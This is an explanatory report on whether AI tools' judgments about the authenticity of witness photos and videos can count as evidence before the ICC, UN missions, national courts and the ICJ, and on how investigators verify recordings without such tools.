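# Should AI authenticity judgments count as evidence in atrocity accountability work?

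## What is being judged, and by whom

User-generated evidence is photographs, video or audio that ordinary people record on their own devices and that someone later uses to establish facts. It plays a large part in investigating atrocity crimes (war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide). Almost anyone can now fabricate a convincing image or video, so people who come across such a recording often ask an AI tool whether it is real. The tool's output is an AI authenticity judgment, which may class the item as real, fabricated, altered or from another event. Some of the people asking are investigators and lawyers, which raises the question of whether the judgment can itself count as evidence.

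### Witness recordings since 2011

Heavy reliance on witnesses' recordings began in Syria. In 2011, Syrians started to film atrocities on their phones while their government shut out foreign reporters and international observers, as Hamilton and Okeowo recount in *Digital Evidence* (2025). After the chemical weapons attack of 21 August 2013, people uploaded hundreds of videos within hours, according to MediaShift (2014). The volume kept growing. Deutch and McAvoy, two staff members of Mnemonic, the organisation behind the Syrian Archive, wrote in *40 years' Worth of Footage from Syria Alone* (2021) that civil society had documented more human rights violations in the preceding decade than ever before. The Syrian Archive held more than 3.5 million videos, according to the Blinken Open Society Archives. Its staff had analysed 650,000 of them and verified 80,000, a little over 2% of the total.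 That backlog is a large part of the appeal of automated tools.

Atrocity investigators depend on this material more than ordinary police do. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a handbook by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, lists the reasons. International investigations often start long after the events because they need political and legal approval. The state concerned may refuse entry. Investigators who get in may be unable to reach the site or interview people safely, and most have no police powers there.

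The law professor Hamilton coined the term "user-generated evidence" in 2018 for recordings that citizens make with the intent of helping to hold wrongdoers to account. Later writers have mostly dropped the requirement of intent. McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026), in *New evidence, new challenges*, include anything an ordinary citizen records and a party then uses in adjudication, even files found on seized phones and never put online. This wider definition is more useful here because some of the most damaging footage comes from soldiers who filmed themselves or their comrades with no thought of a trial.

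In August 2017, the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for atrocity crimes, issued a warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli. The Court accused him of committing or ordering 33 murders in Benghazi, as Ristovska (2019) notes in *Human Rights Collectives as Visual Experts*. BuzzFeed reported that this was the first ICC warrant based mostly on images or videos from social media. Al-Werfalli died before he could appear, and Ahmad al-Mahdi, the defendant in an earlier case that relied on video, about the destruction of cultural property in Mali, pleaded guilty, so no defence lawyer challenged the footage at trial in either case. The Court said more about video evidence in its 2024 judgment in *Al Hassan*, also about Mali, where it relied heavily on independent corroboration of journalists' videos. Two judgments in 2025 dealt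 only briefly with material from Facebook. Galpin (2025) observed in *The Social Media Battlefield* that the ICC had still not ruled on whether user-generated evidence collected from social media is admissible, although the war in Ukraine had by then produced an enormous supply of it.

National courts have also used this kind of evidence. *Trust in Evidence in an Era of Deepfakes*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, cites prosecutions in Finland, Germany and Sweden, and the warrant a French court issued in November 2023 for Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, over the use of chemical weapons.

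Much of the work happens outside courts. UN fact-finding missions and commissions of inquiry investigate a particular country or conflict and publish findings, but they cannot convict anyone. Murray, McDermott and Koenig (2022), in *Mapping the Use of Open Source Research in UN Human Rights Investigations*, drew on 23 interviews to describe how these bodies use online material. When India kept UN investigators out of Kashmir, the UN human rights office produced a report in 2018 that was its first to rest almost entirely on public sources. One investigator told Murray and colleagues about a circulating clip of a man being shot. The investigator then found the livestream of the whole sequence, in which the man never posed a threat to the soldiers. Since 2016 the UN has also set up bodies to gather and preserve evidence for later use, covering Syria, Myanmar and the crimes of Islamic State in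 Iraq. D'Alessandra and Sutherland (2021) describe these bodies as a new generation of accountability mechanisms.

Human rights groups are often the first to handle a recording. WITNESS, an organisation that has worked with video evidence for three decades, trained Rohingya archivists to catalogue footage of the Myanmar military's attacks on their villages. Hamilton and Okeowo illustrate why the archivists' knowledge mattered with two separate village tracts, Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung, whose names an outsider could easily have taken for two spellings of one place. An error like that in the catalogue would be passed on to every later user of the video, as would an early verdict that the video is fake.

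### Authentication, verification, admissibility and weight

Authentication means showing that an item is what the person offering it says it is. Verification is the investigators' work of checking an item's source, its file and its content, including where and when someone made it. The two overlap, and good verification usually supplies the material for authentication, but one can succeed without the other. OHCHR uses the example of a filmed statement. Suppose a soldier says on camera that his unit shelled a village on a certain day. A prosecutor authenticates the video by showing that it is a genuine recording of that soldier. Investigators still have to verify by other means whether the unit shelled the village.

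Archivists use "authentic" in a narrower sense, which causes some confusion. They call an item authentic if nobody has changed it since it was collected. They can check this with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. A deepfake (an image, video or sound recording fabricated with machine learning) can pass this check, because the hash shows only that the file hasn't changed.

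Admissibility is whether a court will consider an item at all, and weight is how much the item counts once the court considers it. An ICC judge interviewed by McDermott and colleagues imagined a video shot from a kilometre away on a shaking phone. A court could admit the video because it is relevant and nobody disputes its origin, but give it almost no weight because no one can make out what it shows. The ICC often decides both admissibility and weight at the end of the trial, so the parties may not learn for years how the judges assessed a particular clip.

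### What the tools judge

Four kinds of tool produce answers about authenticity, and they work on different things:

- A detector is a trained model that scores how far a file resembles AI-generated or AI-altered media.
- A watermark reader looks for a watermark, a hidden signal that some generating tools put into their output so that matching software can recognise it.
- A provenance check reads a provenance credential, which is signed data attached to a file that records how someone captured and edited it.
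- A general chatbot is an all-purpose assistant to which a user can show an image and ask whether it is real, and which answers in ordinary prose.

A provenance check need not involve AI, but people also use it to judge whether content is authentic. WITNESS has proposed a benchmark for detection tools because it sees a gap between their technical capabilities and their practical application.

These tools examine only the file, but a court also wants to know what event it shows. One ICC judge recalled a television channel that broadcast footage from Syria as if it came from Ukraine. A detector that classed that footage as camera-made would have been right, even though the caption was false. The footage might also have been good evidence of something that happened in Syria. Authentication always concerns an item together with a claim about it, so the same clip can be authentic when a party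 offers it as footage of Syria but not when a party offers it as footage of Ukraine. Another judge raised the possibility of a genuine recording of a staged scene, which a detector would also pass.

An altered photograph can also be sound evidence of where someone was. Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI* describes an example from the European Court of Human Rights case *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. A Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, had posted a picture of himself in front of a column of tanks, and investigators used it to place him and his unit at Pavlovka, a site from which Russian artillery fired into Ukraine in 2014. Two versions were in circulation, one with a number visible on a tank and one without, and Russia cited the difference as a sign of fakery. Tarasov had himself replaced his profile picture with the version that lacked the number, and the court rejected Russia's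 objection in 2022. A tool that classed the later version as altered would have been correct, but it would have been wrong to conclude from that result that Tarasov had not stood in front of those tanks.

Simple edits can also mislead viewers. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, warns of "shallowfakes", which people make by cutting footage, changing its speed or applying filters. Its example is a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her seem drunk. Such a clip may contain no AI-generated material, so a detector built to find that material is unlikely to flag it.

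### False debunks and missed fakes

A tool can make two kinds of error: a false debunk, where it judges an authentic item to be fabricated, altered or from another event, and a missed fake, where it judges a fabricated item to be authentic.

False debunks do the most harm to victims and to the people who filmed, some of them at considerable risk, and they help whoever committed the crime. Officials were dismissing genuine footage well before generative AI made it easy. In October 2020 Nigerian soldiers opened fire on protesters at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos, and a witness streamed the shooting live. According to Hamilton and Okeowo, the army first denied having been there, and the information minister accused the witness of spreading fake news. Protesters had the footage but lacked the skills to defend it, and many felt vindicated only when CNN published its own investigation a month later.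 A government in that position would now be helped further if an AI tool gave the wrong answer, as happened with an authentic photograph of a cemetery in Minab, Iran. The existence of convincing fakes also makes it easier for wrongdoers to dismiss real evidence, an advantage legal scholars call the liar's dividend.

An undetected fake can implicate an innocent person. False footage can also exonerate the guilty, as UKRI's *Can deepfakes undermine justice?* points out. A fake that a court has relied on damages later cases too, because the defence can bring it up in every one. The ICC seems a likely place for someone to try to introduce a fake, and one of its judges called the court "the prime target for something like that".

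A fake accepted as genuine is more likely to be caught than a genuine video rejected as fake, though neither error is always worse. If a party offers a fake at trial, the other side has a strong incentive to challenge it. If an investigator discards a genuine video at the sorting stage because a detector scored it as likely fake, there may be no opposing party to challenge that decision. The person who filmed it may never learn it was discarded, and a defendant it might have cleared will not know it existed.

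### Three possible roles for an AI judgment

An AI authenticity judgment may guide an investigator, support an expert's opinion, or stand as evidence by itself, and whether it should count as evidence is a separate question for each use. Investigators already make a similar distinction for recordings. Murray and colleagues classify them as lead evidence, corroboration of other evidence, or direct evidence of a violation. Lead evidence does not prove any fact at issue but points to further inquiries.

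Guiding an investigator is the most modest use. With millions of videos and few analysts, sorting is unavoidable, and a detector score can help an investigator decide which files to examine first. The danger is in using the score to exclude files from review altogether. Suppose, for illustration, that nearly all of the Syrian Archive's 3.5 million videos are authentic and that a tool wrongly flags 1% of them as fake. That would be about 35,000 authentic videos. An analyst can still correct the mistake if a flag only moves a video down the queue, but if the flag removes the video, the tool's result is in effect final, even though no court has seen the file.

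A forensic examiner might instead study a video's metadata, compare its landscape with satellite images and trace its first appearance online, then run a detector as one more check and mention the result in a report. The opinion is the examiner's own, and a lawyer can ask about every step behind it. If the examiner would have reached the same conclusion without the detector, the score adds a little reassurance and an error in it does little damage. Otherwise, the examiner is mainly lending professional credentials to the tool's result, and a court should treat that opinion with the same caution as a score submitted on its own.

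The most demanding use of an AI judgment is to offer its output alone as proof that a recording is real or fake. UN practice with recordings gives some support for this, since Murray and colleagues found two investigative bodies that accepted open source material as direct evidence once people had verified it. ICC judges, however, were wary of relying heavily on a single recording. One called it "dangerous" to rely on one piece of user-generated evidence as direct evidence, and another preferred not to depend on any single item in case it caused problems on appeal. A video of a shooting at least shows the shooting, whereas a detector's score is software's estimate about the video, one step further from the event. When a party offers that estimate without an examiner, the court cannot question anyone about the particular file, and the case for relying on the estimate depends on how often the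 tool is wrong about recordings of the same kind.

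## Finding the standard the evidence must meet

How reliable an AI authenticity judgment has to be depends on the decision it informs. An ICC judge can issue an arrest warrant on much less proof than a conviction requires, and a UN mission also needs less proof than a criminal court does. The ICC's founding treaty and rules contain no numerical threshold and no special provision for AI tools, so investigators have to use general rules and a small number of rulings to work out what judges will want.

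### The ICC's rules on admissibility

Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, lets judges rule on the relevance or admissibility of any evidence. They consider factors including its probative value (how far it helps to prove a fact) and any prejudice it may cause to a fair trial or to the fair evaluation of a witness's testimony. Authenticity matters here because a fabricated video has no probative value as a record of the event it seems to show. McDermott and colleagues note that the ICC has no specific rule excluding inauthentic content, although judges could exclude it on that ground.

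Rule 63 of the Court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence lets the judges assess all evidence freely. No rule fixes in advance which kinds of evidence can prove a fact or how much weight each kind carries, and national evidence law does not bind the Court. Rule 63 also forbids a chamber (the panel of judges hearing a case) from legally requiring corroboration to prove a crime. A single video could therefore be enough in principle, although judges still look for corroboration in practice.

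Article 69(7) excludes even convincing evidence if it was obtained by violating the Statute or internationally recognised human rights, and either the violation casts substantial doubt on its reliability or admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. In May 2021, the chamber in *Al Hassan* held that a party seeking exclusion under Article 69(7) must prove that these criteria are met, but that when a party challenges evidence under Article 69(4), the side introducing it bears the burden of proof. A prosecutor who offers a witness's video should therefore expect to defend it if the defence calls it fake.

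The ICC tends to leave such rulings to the final judgment, a practice lawyers call the submission approach, which makes this harder to plan for. Parties must still raise objections when the other side submits an item. The ICC's *Decision on the First Yekatom Defence Request for Submission* (2024) deferred ruling on the relevance and probative value of a batch of audio-visual items, in a trial with 19,590 formally submitted items of documentary evidence. A party relying on an AI tool could learn only from the final judgment that the judges found the tool's testing inadequate, when it is too late to commission better tests.

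The approach also leaves practitioners with fewer rulings to learn from. Irving and Rewald (2025) say in *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* that they had warned about this earlier. The two lawyers led the development of the Leiden Guidelines, which draw on the case law of international courts to set out what judges look for in digitally derived evidence. According to the Leiden Guidelines' *Videos*, a court may admit a video once its prima facie authenticity is established, meaning there is enough to treat it as genuine unless someone shows otherwise. The court can then draw inferences from the content as far as it allows a definite finding. In the *Ntaganda* case, the judges gave the defence 15 more minutes with two witnesses to introduce a video through them.

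The guidelines are a useful guide to past practice, but they do not bind the judges. The International Nuremberg Principles Academy's *E-Procedure* (2025) found that several organisations had written standards for the same tasks, that it was unclear which should prevail, and that the ICC had not adopted any of them. The Berkeley Protocol does not bind the Court either.

### From arrest warrant to conviction

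To issue an arrest warrant, ICC judges need "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction. This must be a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, but not necessarily the only one. To send the case to trial, they need "substantial grounds to believe" it. The prosecutor must then offer concrete and tangible proof and a clear line of reasoning. The judges who ruled in April 2026 on the charges against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, stressed that a chamber cannot conclusively determine the probative value of evidence at that stage.

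A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the *Ngudjolo* case, ICC judges explained that such a doubt must rest on logic and common sense and have a rational link to the evidence, a lack of evidence or inconsistencies in the evidence. In *Bemba and others* (2018), the Appeals Chamber held that when a finding depends on an inference from circumstantial evidence, that inference must be the only reasonable one. Suppose a prosecutor's only proof that a commander was at a massacre is a video, and the only support for the video's authenticity is that a detector found no sign of AI. The defence could answer that the detector misses fakes made with newer software. Unless the prosecutor can rule that out, it remains a reasonable explanation that the video is fake.

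These standards apply to the accusation and the facts essential to it, not to every exhibit. If five credible witnesses describe a shooting and a video supports them, the judges can convict without being certain that the video is authentic. But if the video is the only proof of an essential fact, its authenticity must in effect meet the standard for conviction.

The ICC's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) for Mahmoud al-Werfalli shows how much judges could rely on video at the lowest standard. The prosecutor applied for it on 1 August 2017, nine days after the last video appeared online, and the judges issued it two weeks later. They set out seven incidents with 33 victims, and for each they essentially describe footage. In the first, al-Werfalli shoots a hooded person whose arms are in the air. In the last, he reads from a document that he calls a decree, dated 17 July 2017. On his orders, gunmen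 then shoot 15 kneeling prisoners in groups of five. He and two other men shoot three more, and another segment shows two more people being killed.

The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that he had personally killed six of the victims and ordered the deaths of the other 27. For eight of those 27, the only sign of an order in the footage is that he raises his left hand and sweeps it down, which the judges thought suggested a command to fire. That was enough for a warrant, but at trial the prosecution would have had to rule out any other reasonable reading of the gesture if it had no other evidence of an order.

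The judges did not explain in the warrant how the videos had been authenticated. They gave a posting date for each incident and cited data indicating that the video of the last one may have been uploaded in the Benghazi area. They also had recordings and summaries of witness interviews, the brigade's internal orders, posts by its media centre, and reports by outside organisations. This material gave the videos a context that a lone clip from an unknown account would lack. The warrant is good evidence that ICC judges will act on social media footage early in a case, but a poor guide to the authentication they would require before convicting.

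### What trial judges have accepted as authentic

The fullest example involving video comes from *Al Hassan*. The ICC's *Questions and answers* (2024) records that a majority of the trial chamber convicted Al Hassan of some of the war crimes and crimes against humanity charged over events in Timbuktu in 2012 and 2013. The defence challenged the authenticity and integrity of some prosecution videos that nobody had formally authenticated. According to McDermott and colleagues, the judges nevertheless found them reliable for four reasons. A witness identified the places where some of them were filmed. A geolocation expert, who uses what is visible in footage to work out where it was shot, identified the same likely locations. Another expert used metadata to indicate when the files had been modified. Other videos that had been authenticated showed similar scenes.

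Parties in the courtroom could also check some of the locations. SITU's *ICC Digital Platform and the Al Hassan Case* describes a digital model of Timbuktu built partly from laser scans by the Court's forensic team. The prosecution placed historical footage inside a detailed model of the Islamic Police headquarters so everyone could see how well they matched. A defence lawyer can question this kind of check more easily than a detector score, by pointing to a window or wall that does not fit. A detector result could have been a fifth reason for accepting the Al Hassan videos, but the judges accepted them without one.

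In July 2025 another chamber ruled directly on the authenticity of digital records when it convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona of crimes in the Central African Republic. The evidence included about 943 items related to Facebook and about 104 related to call data records (logs of which phones were in contact and when). Irving and Rewald report that the judges rejected the argument that nobody had properly authenticated the records. Irish authorities had obtained the Facebook data from the company, and the judges saw no reason to doubt that the evidence matched what the company had supplied. They dismissed "mere submissions" of tampering as speculative.

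They also refused to presume that all Facebook material is unreliable just because users can post false information, and said that such material needs to be assessed case by case. Irving and Rewald see this as a stand against the liar's dividend. The European Court of Human Rights had reasoned similarly about the photograph of the Russian soldier in front of the tanks, finding that Russia's references to "potential" fakery fell well short of establishing fabrication. A general warning that fakes exist is therefore unlikely to persuade a court to reject an item that has other support. Neither ruling settles whether an AI tool's verdict of "likely fake" would be specific enough to do so.

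The judges held that the Facebook material, even if authenticated, has little probative value without a statement or testimony from someone who took part in the exchange, wrote the post or otherwise knows about the contents. IP addresses, which identify internet connections, were not enough to prove where a user was. A detector could not have supplied a witness or proved a user's location.

The judges treated call data records more generously, saying they could generally be presumed reliable because automated systems produce them in the ordinary course of business, people with relevant expertise oversee their collection, and the network operator benefits from their accuracy. An opponent can rebut the presumption with specific examples of irregularities in how the data were collected, stored, formatted or transmitted. It would be hard to claim the same presumption for a detector score, even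 though it is also automated, because someone usually produces it after a dispute has arisen and the model may do well on one kind of file and badly on another.

Unlike the Facebook data, most witness videos also don't come from a company that could supply the records to the authorities. Opinio Juris' *Old Doubts, New Doubts* (2024) describes a mock hearing over a more typical item, a video of an airstrike in Yemen found on Twitter. The prosecution's expert explained how investigators had established the place and time and searched online for corroboration. The defence replied that the source was unknown, the metadata was unavailable, the clip was an edited copy that spliced two videos together, and search algorithms had biased its discovery. A finding that the pixels came from a camera would answer few of these objections, because they concern the file's source and history.

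### What ICC judges said in interviews

Few rulings are available, so the interviews that McDermott and colleagues held with ICC judges are the best evidence of how the Court might treat user-generated evidence in future. Between October 2022 and March 2025, they spoke to 12 judges, 11 sitting and one recently retired. This is a large share of the bench, which has 18 judges. Four interviews were over Zoom, and most of the others were in person in The Hague. The researchers promised anonymity, and two of them coded the transcripts independently before comparing themes.

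Almost all the judges mentioned knowing the source when discussing reliability. One called information about the source "the first port of call", and another said that when a photographer comes to testify, everything depends on that person's credibility. If the source is unknown, a third judge would look at the metadata, whether the person was really at the scene, and what they could have seen from there. Others mentioned expert testimony and corroboration. These answers fit the trial rulings well and suggest that an investigator with limited time should look for the person who filmed a clip before paying for another software test.

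The judges differed over when a party should have to prove that a recording is authentic. One said that the party relying on a recording must prove it is real, with support from testimony in court. Another thought it inefficient to demand technical proof for every video when the other side does not dispute it, but said that judges should be able to ask for proof as soon as they have doubts. Both put the burden on the party offering the video, but under the second view that party needs to provide technical proof only when somebody raises a doubt.

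That relies heavily on the opponent's ability to spot a problem. Several judges trusted lawyers not to submit evidence they knew to be fake and to challenge the other side's evidence vigorously. But one worried that defence teams lack the resources to go through huge collections of videos. A poorly funded defence may therefore miss a fake.

Nine of the 12 judges had heard the word "deepfake" before the study. Of the other three, two first learned about deepfakes from the researchers' consent form and information sheet. The judges did not expect lawyers to get real evidence excluded just by suggesting that AI might have made it. One said a party would need a reasonable basis for alleging tampering, and the Court would not disregard a video just because someone called it a deepfake. Only one judge wanted new admissibility rules, but the judges saw a need for training. One said the ICC would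 have to become a "high-tech criminal court", with proper databases and experts to run them.

McDermott and colleagues are optimistic that the Court can adapt. The interviews support the view that judges are generally cautious, but show less clearly that they are ready to assess AI tools. The published answers are mostly about fake recordings, so they only indirectly indicate how a judge would treat a detector's score. The interviewers also reassured one judge that a very convincing deepfake of the kind of video seen in these trials would be rather difficult to make. Generating software has improved a great deal since then, so confidence based on that difficulty now deserves less weight.

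### UN missions

Human rights investigations usually apply the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", according to the International Nuremberg Principles Academy, though the wording varies and the standard can change with a mission's mandate. The UN commission of inquiry on Syria, for example, used "reasonable suspicion" in 2011. The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar defined the standard more fully in its 2018 report, requiring enough reliable first-hand information, consistent with other information, for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably conclude that an incident or pattern of conduct had occurred.

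The phrase is almost identical to the ICC's test for an arrest warrant, but a warrant starts a process in which a defence lawyer can later challenge the evidence. After a mission reports, there may never be a hearing where anyone cross-examines the person who verified a video. The mission's own checking therefore matters more than the modest standard might suggest.

The Myanmar mission reported holding 875 in-depth interviews, obtaining satellite imagery and authenticating documents, photographs and videos. It cross-checked its information against other sources and took specialist advice on digital verification. In its June 2024 report on the Gaza war, the UN commission of inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel said it had verified thousands of open-source items through "advanced forensic analysis". It also used interviews, satellite images and forensic medical reports.

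Both bodies considered recordings alongside other kinds of evidence, as the judges did in *Al Hassan*. However, these short descriptions omit which software the analysts used, if any, and how many items failed. "Advanced forensic analysis" could mean a careful frame-by-frame examination or a commercial detector, and the two deserve different amounts of trust.

### National courts and the International Court of Justice

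National courts that try foreign atrocities apply their own criminal procedure. In Sweden, judges evaluate evidence freely, much as ICC judges do, and convict only if the prosecutor proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In February 2017 the Stockholm District Court sentenced Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel, to life imprisonment for his part in killing captured government soldiers in 2012. An appeal court upheld the judgment that May. A video of the killings, which *The New York Times* had published in 2013, was central to the case.

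The two sides at trial argued mainly about what the filmed killings meant in law. Sakhanh maintained that he had been carrying out death sentences passed by a rebel court. The judges did not accept that the prisoners had received a fair trial in the short time between their capture and their deaths. This focus on legal meaning seems to be usual. Hausknecht, cited by McDermott and colleagues, found that defendants in national prosecutions of international crimes challenge the relevance of recordings and what they prove much more often than their authenticity. AI tools may change that by giving defendants an easy way to obtain a verdict of "fake", but they would not have helped the Swedish judges decide whether a rebel court's sentence was lawful.

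The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, also weighs evidence freely. In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. It requires much less when a state seeks provisional measures, which are urgent orders made before it decides the case. Under its practice directions, a party that wants to show new photographs or video at a hearing must state their source, the date and circumstances in which they were made, how far they are publicly available and, where relevant, the geographic coordinates.

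Recordings often reach the ICJ indirectly, through UN reports. When the court ordered provisional measures against Myanmar in January 2020, it relied on the findings of the UN fact-finding mission. A mission's mistake about a video could therefore enter a case between states without the judges examining the file. The mission's findings on "reasonable grounds" would not by themselves meet the standard for a final finding of genocide, so a party relying on its report at that stage would do well to return to the recordings and show how the mission verified them.

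| Body | Decision | Standard of proof | Authenticity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC, pre-trial | Issue an arrest warrant | Reasonable grounds to believe | No fixed test; in al-Werfalli's case the judges used videos together with interviews, orders and reports |
| ICC, pre-trial | Send the case to trial | Substantial grounds to believe | No fixed test; the judges' view of the evidence is provisional |
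| ICC, trial | Convict | Beyond reasonable doubt | Free assessment of source, custody, expert analysis and corroboration; the party offering the item bears the burden if challenged under Article 69(4) |
| UN missions and commissions | Publish findings | Usually reasonable grounds to believe | The mission's own verification and comparison with other information |
| Swedish criminal courts | Convict | Beyond reasonable doubt | Free assessment by the judges |
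| ICJ | Find a state responsible for genocide | Fully conclusive evidence | Free assessment; a party showing new video at a hearing must give its source, date and circumstances |

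## Authenticating an item without an AI detector

None of these courts and missions has a fixed test for authenticity, so much depends on how investigators handled and checked a recording. The Berkeley Protocol divides their work into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Investigators often repeat the cycle because they need to search again after a new finding. A detector would normally be used during verification, where it has to add something to checks that already work without it.

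### From search to storage

An inquiry begins with a written question and a list of search terms, ideally in every relevant language and script. OHCHR advises investigators to write down what they know, what they are assuming and what they don't know, and to log the searches that led to useful material. If they monitor accounts or hashtags with an automated tool, they should also record its name, its version and what they entered, and it would be useful to record the same details for an AI detector.

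At the preliminary assessment, investigators decide whether to collect an item. They consider whether it is relevant, looks reliable at first sight and is safe to download, what legal duties come with holding it, and how soon it might disappear. Graphic footage can be very strong evidence of a crime, but platforms are especially likely to remove it. OHCHR therefore recommends saving the most reliable known copy straight away and looking for a better one afterwards. The risk of losing footage is also a good reason not to let a detector reject files at this stage.

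A screenshot may be enough for internal notes. For evidence in court, the minimum is the web address, the page's source code and a capture of the full page with the date and time. It is good practice to also save the video file, its metadata (details about the file, such as when it was made and on what device), the surrounding comments and the uploader's profile. The collector's name, the IP address of the collecting computer and a hash complete the record.

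Investigators then keep one untouched evidentiary copy and analyze only working copies. Specialists recommend at least three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. Because storage media decay, archivists recheck the hashes of random samples from time to time.

These precautions matter because cases take years. The Gambia brought its genocide case against Myanmar in November 2019, and the ICJ ruled on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. WITNESS's *The truth cannot be erased* (2026) reports that the judges also found that Myanmar had burned and bulldozed the sites of its crimes, breaching the court's 2020 order to preserve evidence. Platforms had meanwhile removed graphic videos under their content rules. The Rohingya Genocide Archive has preserved more than 600 videos from vetted sources, each with its metadata, a hash and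 a note of where it came from. In 2020 the archive's founders gave some of its documentation to the UN investigative mechanism for Myanmar, and the judges gave the mechanism's reports "considerable evidential weight". But those reports draw on many kinds of material, so the judgment offers little guidance on how the court would treat one of the videos on its own.

### What a hash and a chain of custody prove

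If an investigator computes a video's hash on the day of collection and a prosecutor gets the same hash four years later, the two files are, for practical purposes, identical. The chain of custody records who held the file in those four years, when, and what they did with it. Together, the matching hashes and the custody record are a good answer to an accusation that someone tampered with the video after collection.

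A hash can't show whether a video was altered or staged before an investigator collected it. If a man films a beating on Monday, his friend trims the clip and posts it on Tuesday, and an investigator downloads and hashes it on Friday, the hash can only show whether the file has changed since Friday. It would still match if the friend had added a false soundtrack or if actors had staged the beating.

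Two copies of a video can have different hashes even if nobody has tampered with either. Platforms often convert uploaded videos to a new format, which changes the hash. A mismatch shows only that the files are not identical, and an examiner still has to find out why.

A digital signature gives some information about a file's source. A phone or app signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows which key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. Investigators still need other evidence of who was holding the phone and what was happening in front of it.

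### Apps that start the record when someone films

Capture apps try to close the gap between filming and collection. One of the best known is eyeWitness to Atrocities, a free app from the International Bar Association. Mehandru and Koenig write in *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights* that it takes the date and location from three sources and creates a digital fingerprint of the footage. The app then transfers the file to a secure server, so the custody record starts with the phone that filmed it.

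A court in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) was the first to see footage from the app. *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time* reports that fighters from the FDLR, a rebel group founded by Rwandan Hutu refugees, killed 14 people in the village of Lumenje in May 2012 and about 30 in Kamananga nine days later. Two FDLR commanders, known as Castro and Kizito, went on trial before a military court in August 2018. A lawyer on the case had filmed mass graves in the villages in July 2017, and the court saw an extract, according to WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo*. The court could not visit the graves for security reasons, so the footage helped show how extensive they were, according to *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes* (2019). In September the judges convicted both men of crimes against humanity and sentenced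 them to life imprisonment.

This footage was much easier to authenticate than an anonymous clip on social media, because a known lawyer with training in video evidence had filmed the graves and the app recorded where and when. But the lawyer filmed them five years after the attacks. The footage was evidence of what the site looked like in 2017, and the court needed other evidence to establish who had killed the people buried there. International lawyers who worked on the case write in Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes* that photos and video alone will never be enough for a successful prosecution. They also warn that some documentation apps record inaccurate or inconsistent data. Any party at a trial may ask for documents explaining how the software works, and the court may exclude footage from a side that cannot supply them.

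People had captured 100,000 items with the eyeWitness to Atrocities app by October 2026, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities reaches 100,000 footage milestone*. Parties have relied on footage from the app in four court cases in Ukraine, including civil claims before the Commercial Court of Kharkiv.

ProofMode, which WITNESS developed with the Guardian Project, a software group, works alongside a phone's ordinary camera. According to WITNESS's *Why Proof?* (2017), when someone takes a picture, the app signs the file and saves a separate signed sheet of data. The sheet contains the time, the phone's make and model, the network it was using, the file's hash and, if the user has turned on location, the coordinates. Most of this works without an internet connection. A user with no data signal can send a short string from the proof by text message,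 which helps to show later that the picture already existed when the message was sent.

ProofMode has since added support for provenance credentials, but it has less of a record in court. According to an undated notice on Guardian Project's *ProofMode* page, the app has not had a full technical, security or legal audit, and no court has yet tested its chain of custody.

Both apps work only if someone chooses to use them before filming. Soldiers who film their own crimes are unlikely to do this, and so are most bystanders. The coordinates and device details that help authenticate a video could also help a hostile government find the person who made it.

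### Checking the source, the file and the content

Most recordings therefore still need verification from the outside. The Berkeley Protocol has three checks, which investigators compare with one another for consistency.

Investigators start the source check by trying to find out who made or first posted the item. They can usually trace it only to the earliest copy they can find online, because an earlier one may have been deleted or shared in a private messaging group. They look at the account's other posts, its affiliations and whether its owner seems to be in the country concerned. Counsel gives the example of "Syrian Hero Boy", a 2014 video of a boy rescuing a girl under apparent gunfire. Leading news organisations reported it as real, but a professional crew had filmed it in Malta. The account had never posted this kind of video before, which was unusual because people who filmed the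 war in Syria often posted frequently.

OHCHR considers the problem of an unknown author one that investigators can generally overcome by other means. The ICC judges who spoke to McDermott and colleagues put more emphasis on knowing the source, so a party with an anonymous video should expect closer scrutiny of the other checks.

The technical check concerns the file itself. Metadata may show when someone created a video and on what device, but social media platforms routinely strip it, and what remains can mislead. Counsel describes a video with two creation dates in its metadata. Researchers concluded that one was the real date and the other was when somebody had saved the file to a computer. A forensic examiner can also look for signs of editing. An AI detector would be an addition to this technical check.

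The content check covers everything visible or audible in the recording. Investigators look for buildings, plants, insignia, accents and weather, and compare them with facts they can establish independently. They also check whether the recording is complete and internally consistent. In the last phase, analysis, they work out what the verified material proves and what is still missing.

### Fixing place and time

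To geolocate a recording, investigators usually start with large features, such as a ridge line or a minaret, to narrow the search to a region, and then compare smaller features with satellite images. A match on a single tree or lamp post proves little, but a coincidence is very unlikely if a tree, a wall, a bend in the road and two roofs have the same relative positions in both.

Dating a recording from its contents is called chronolocation. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online, can show that a supposedly new image is old. Satellite images taken on different dates can show when a building went up or came down, and a video that includes the building must fit those dates.

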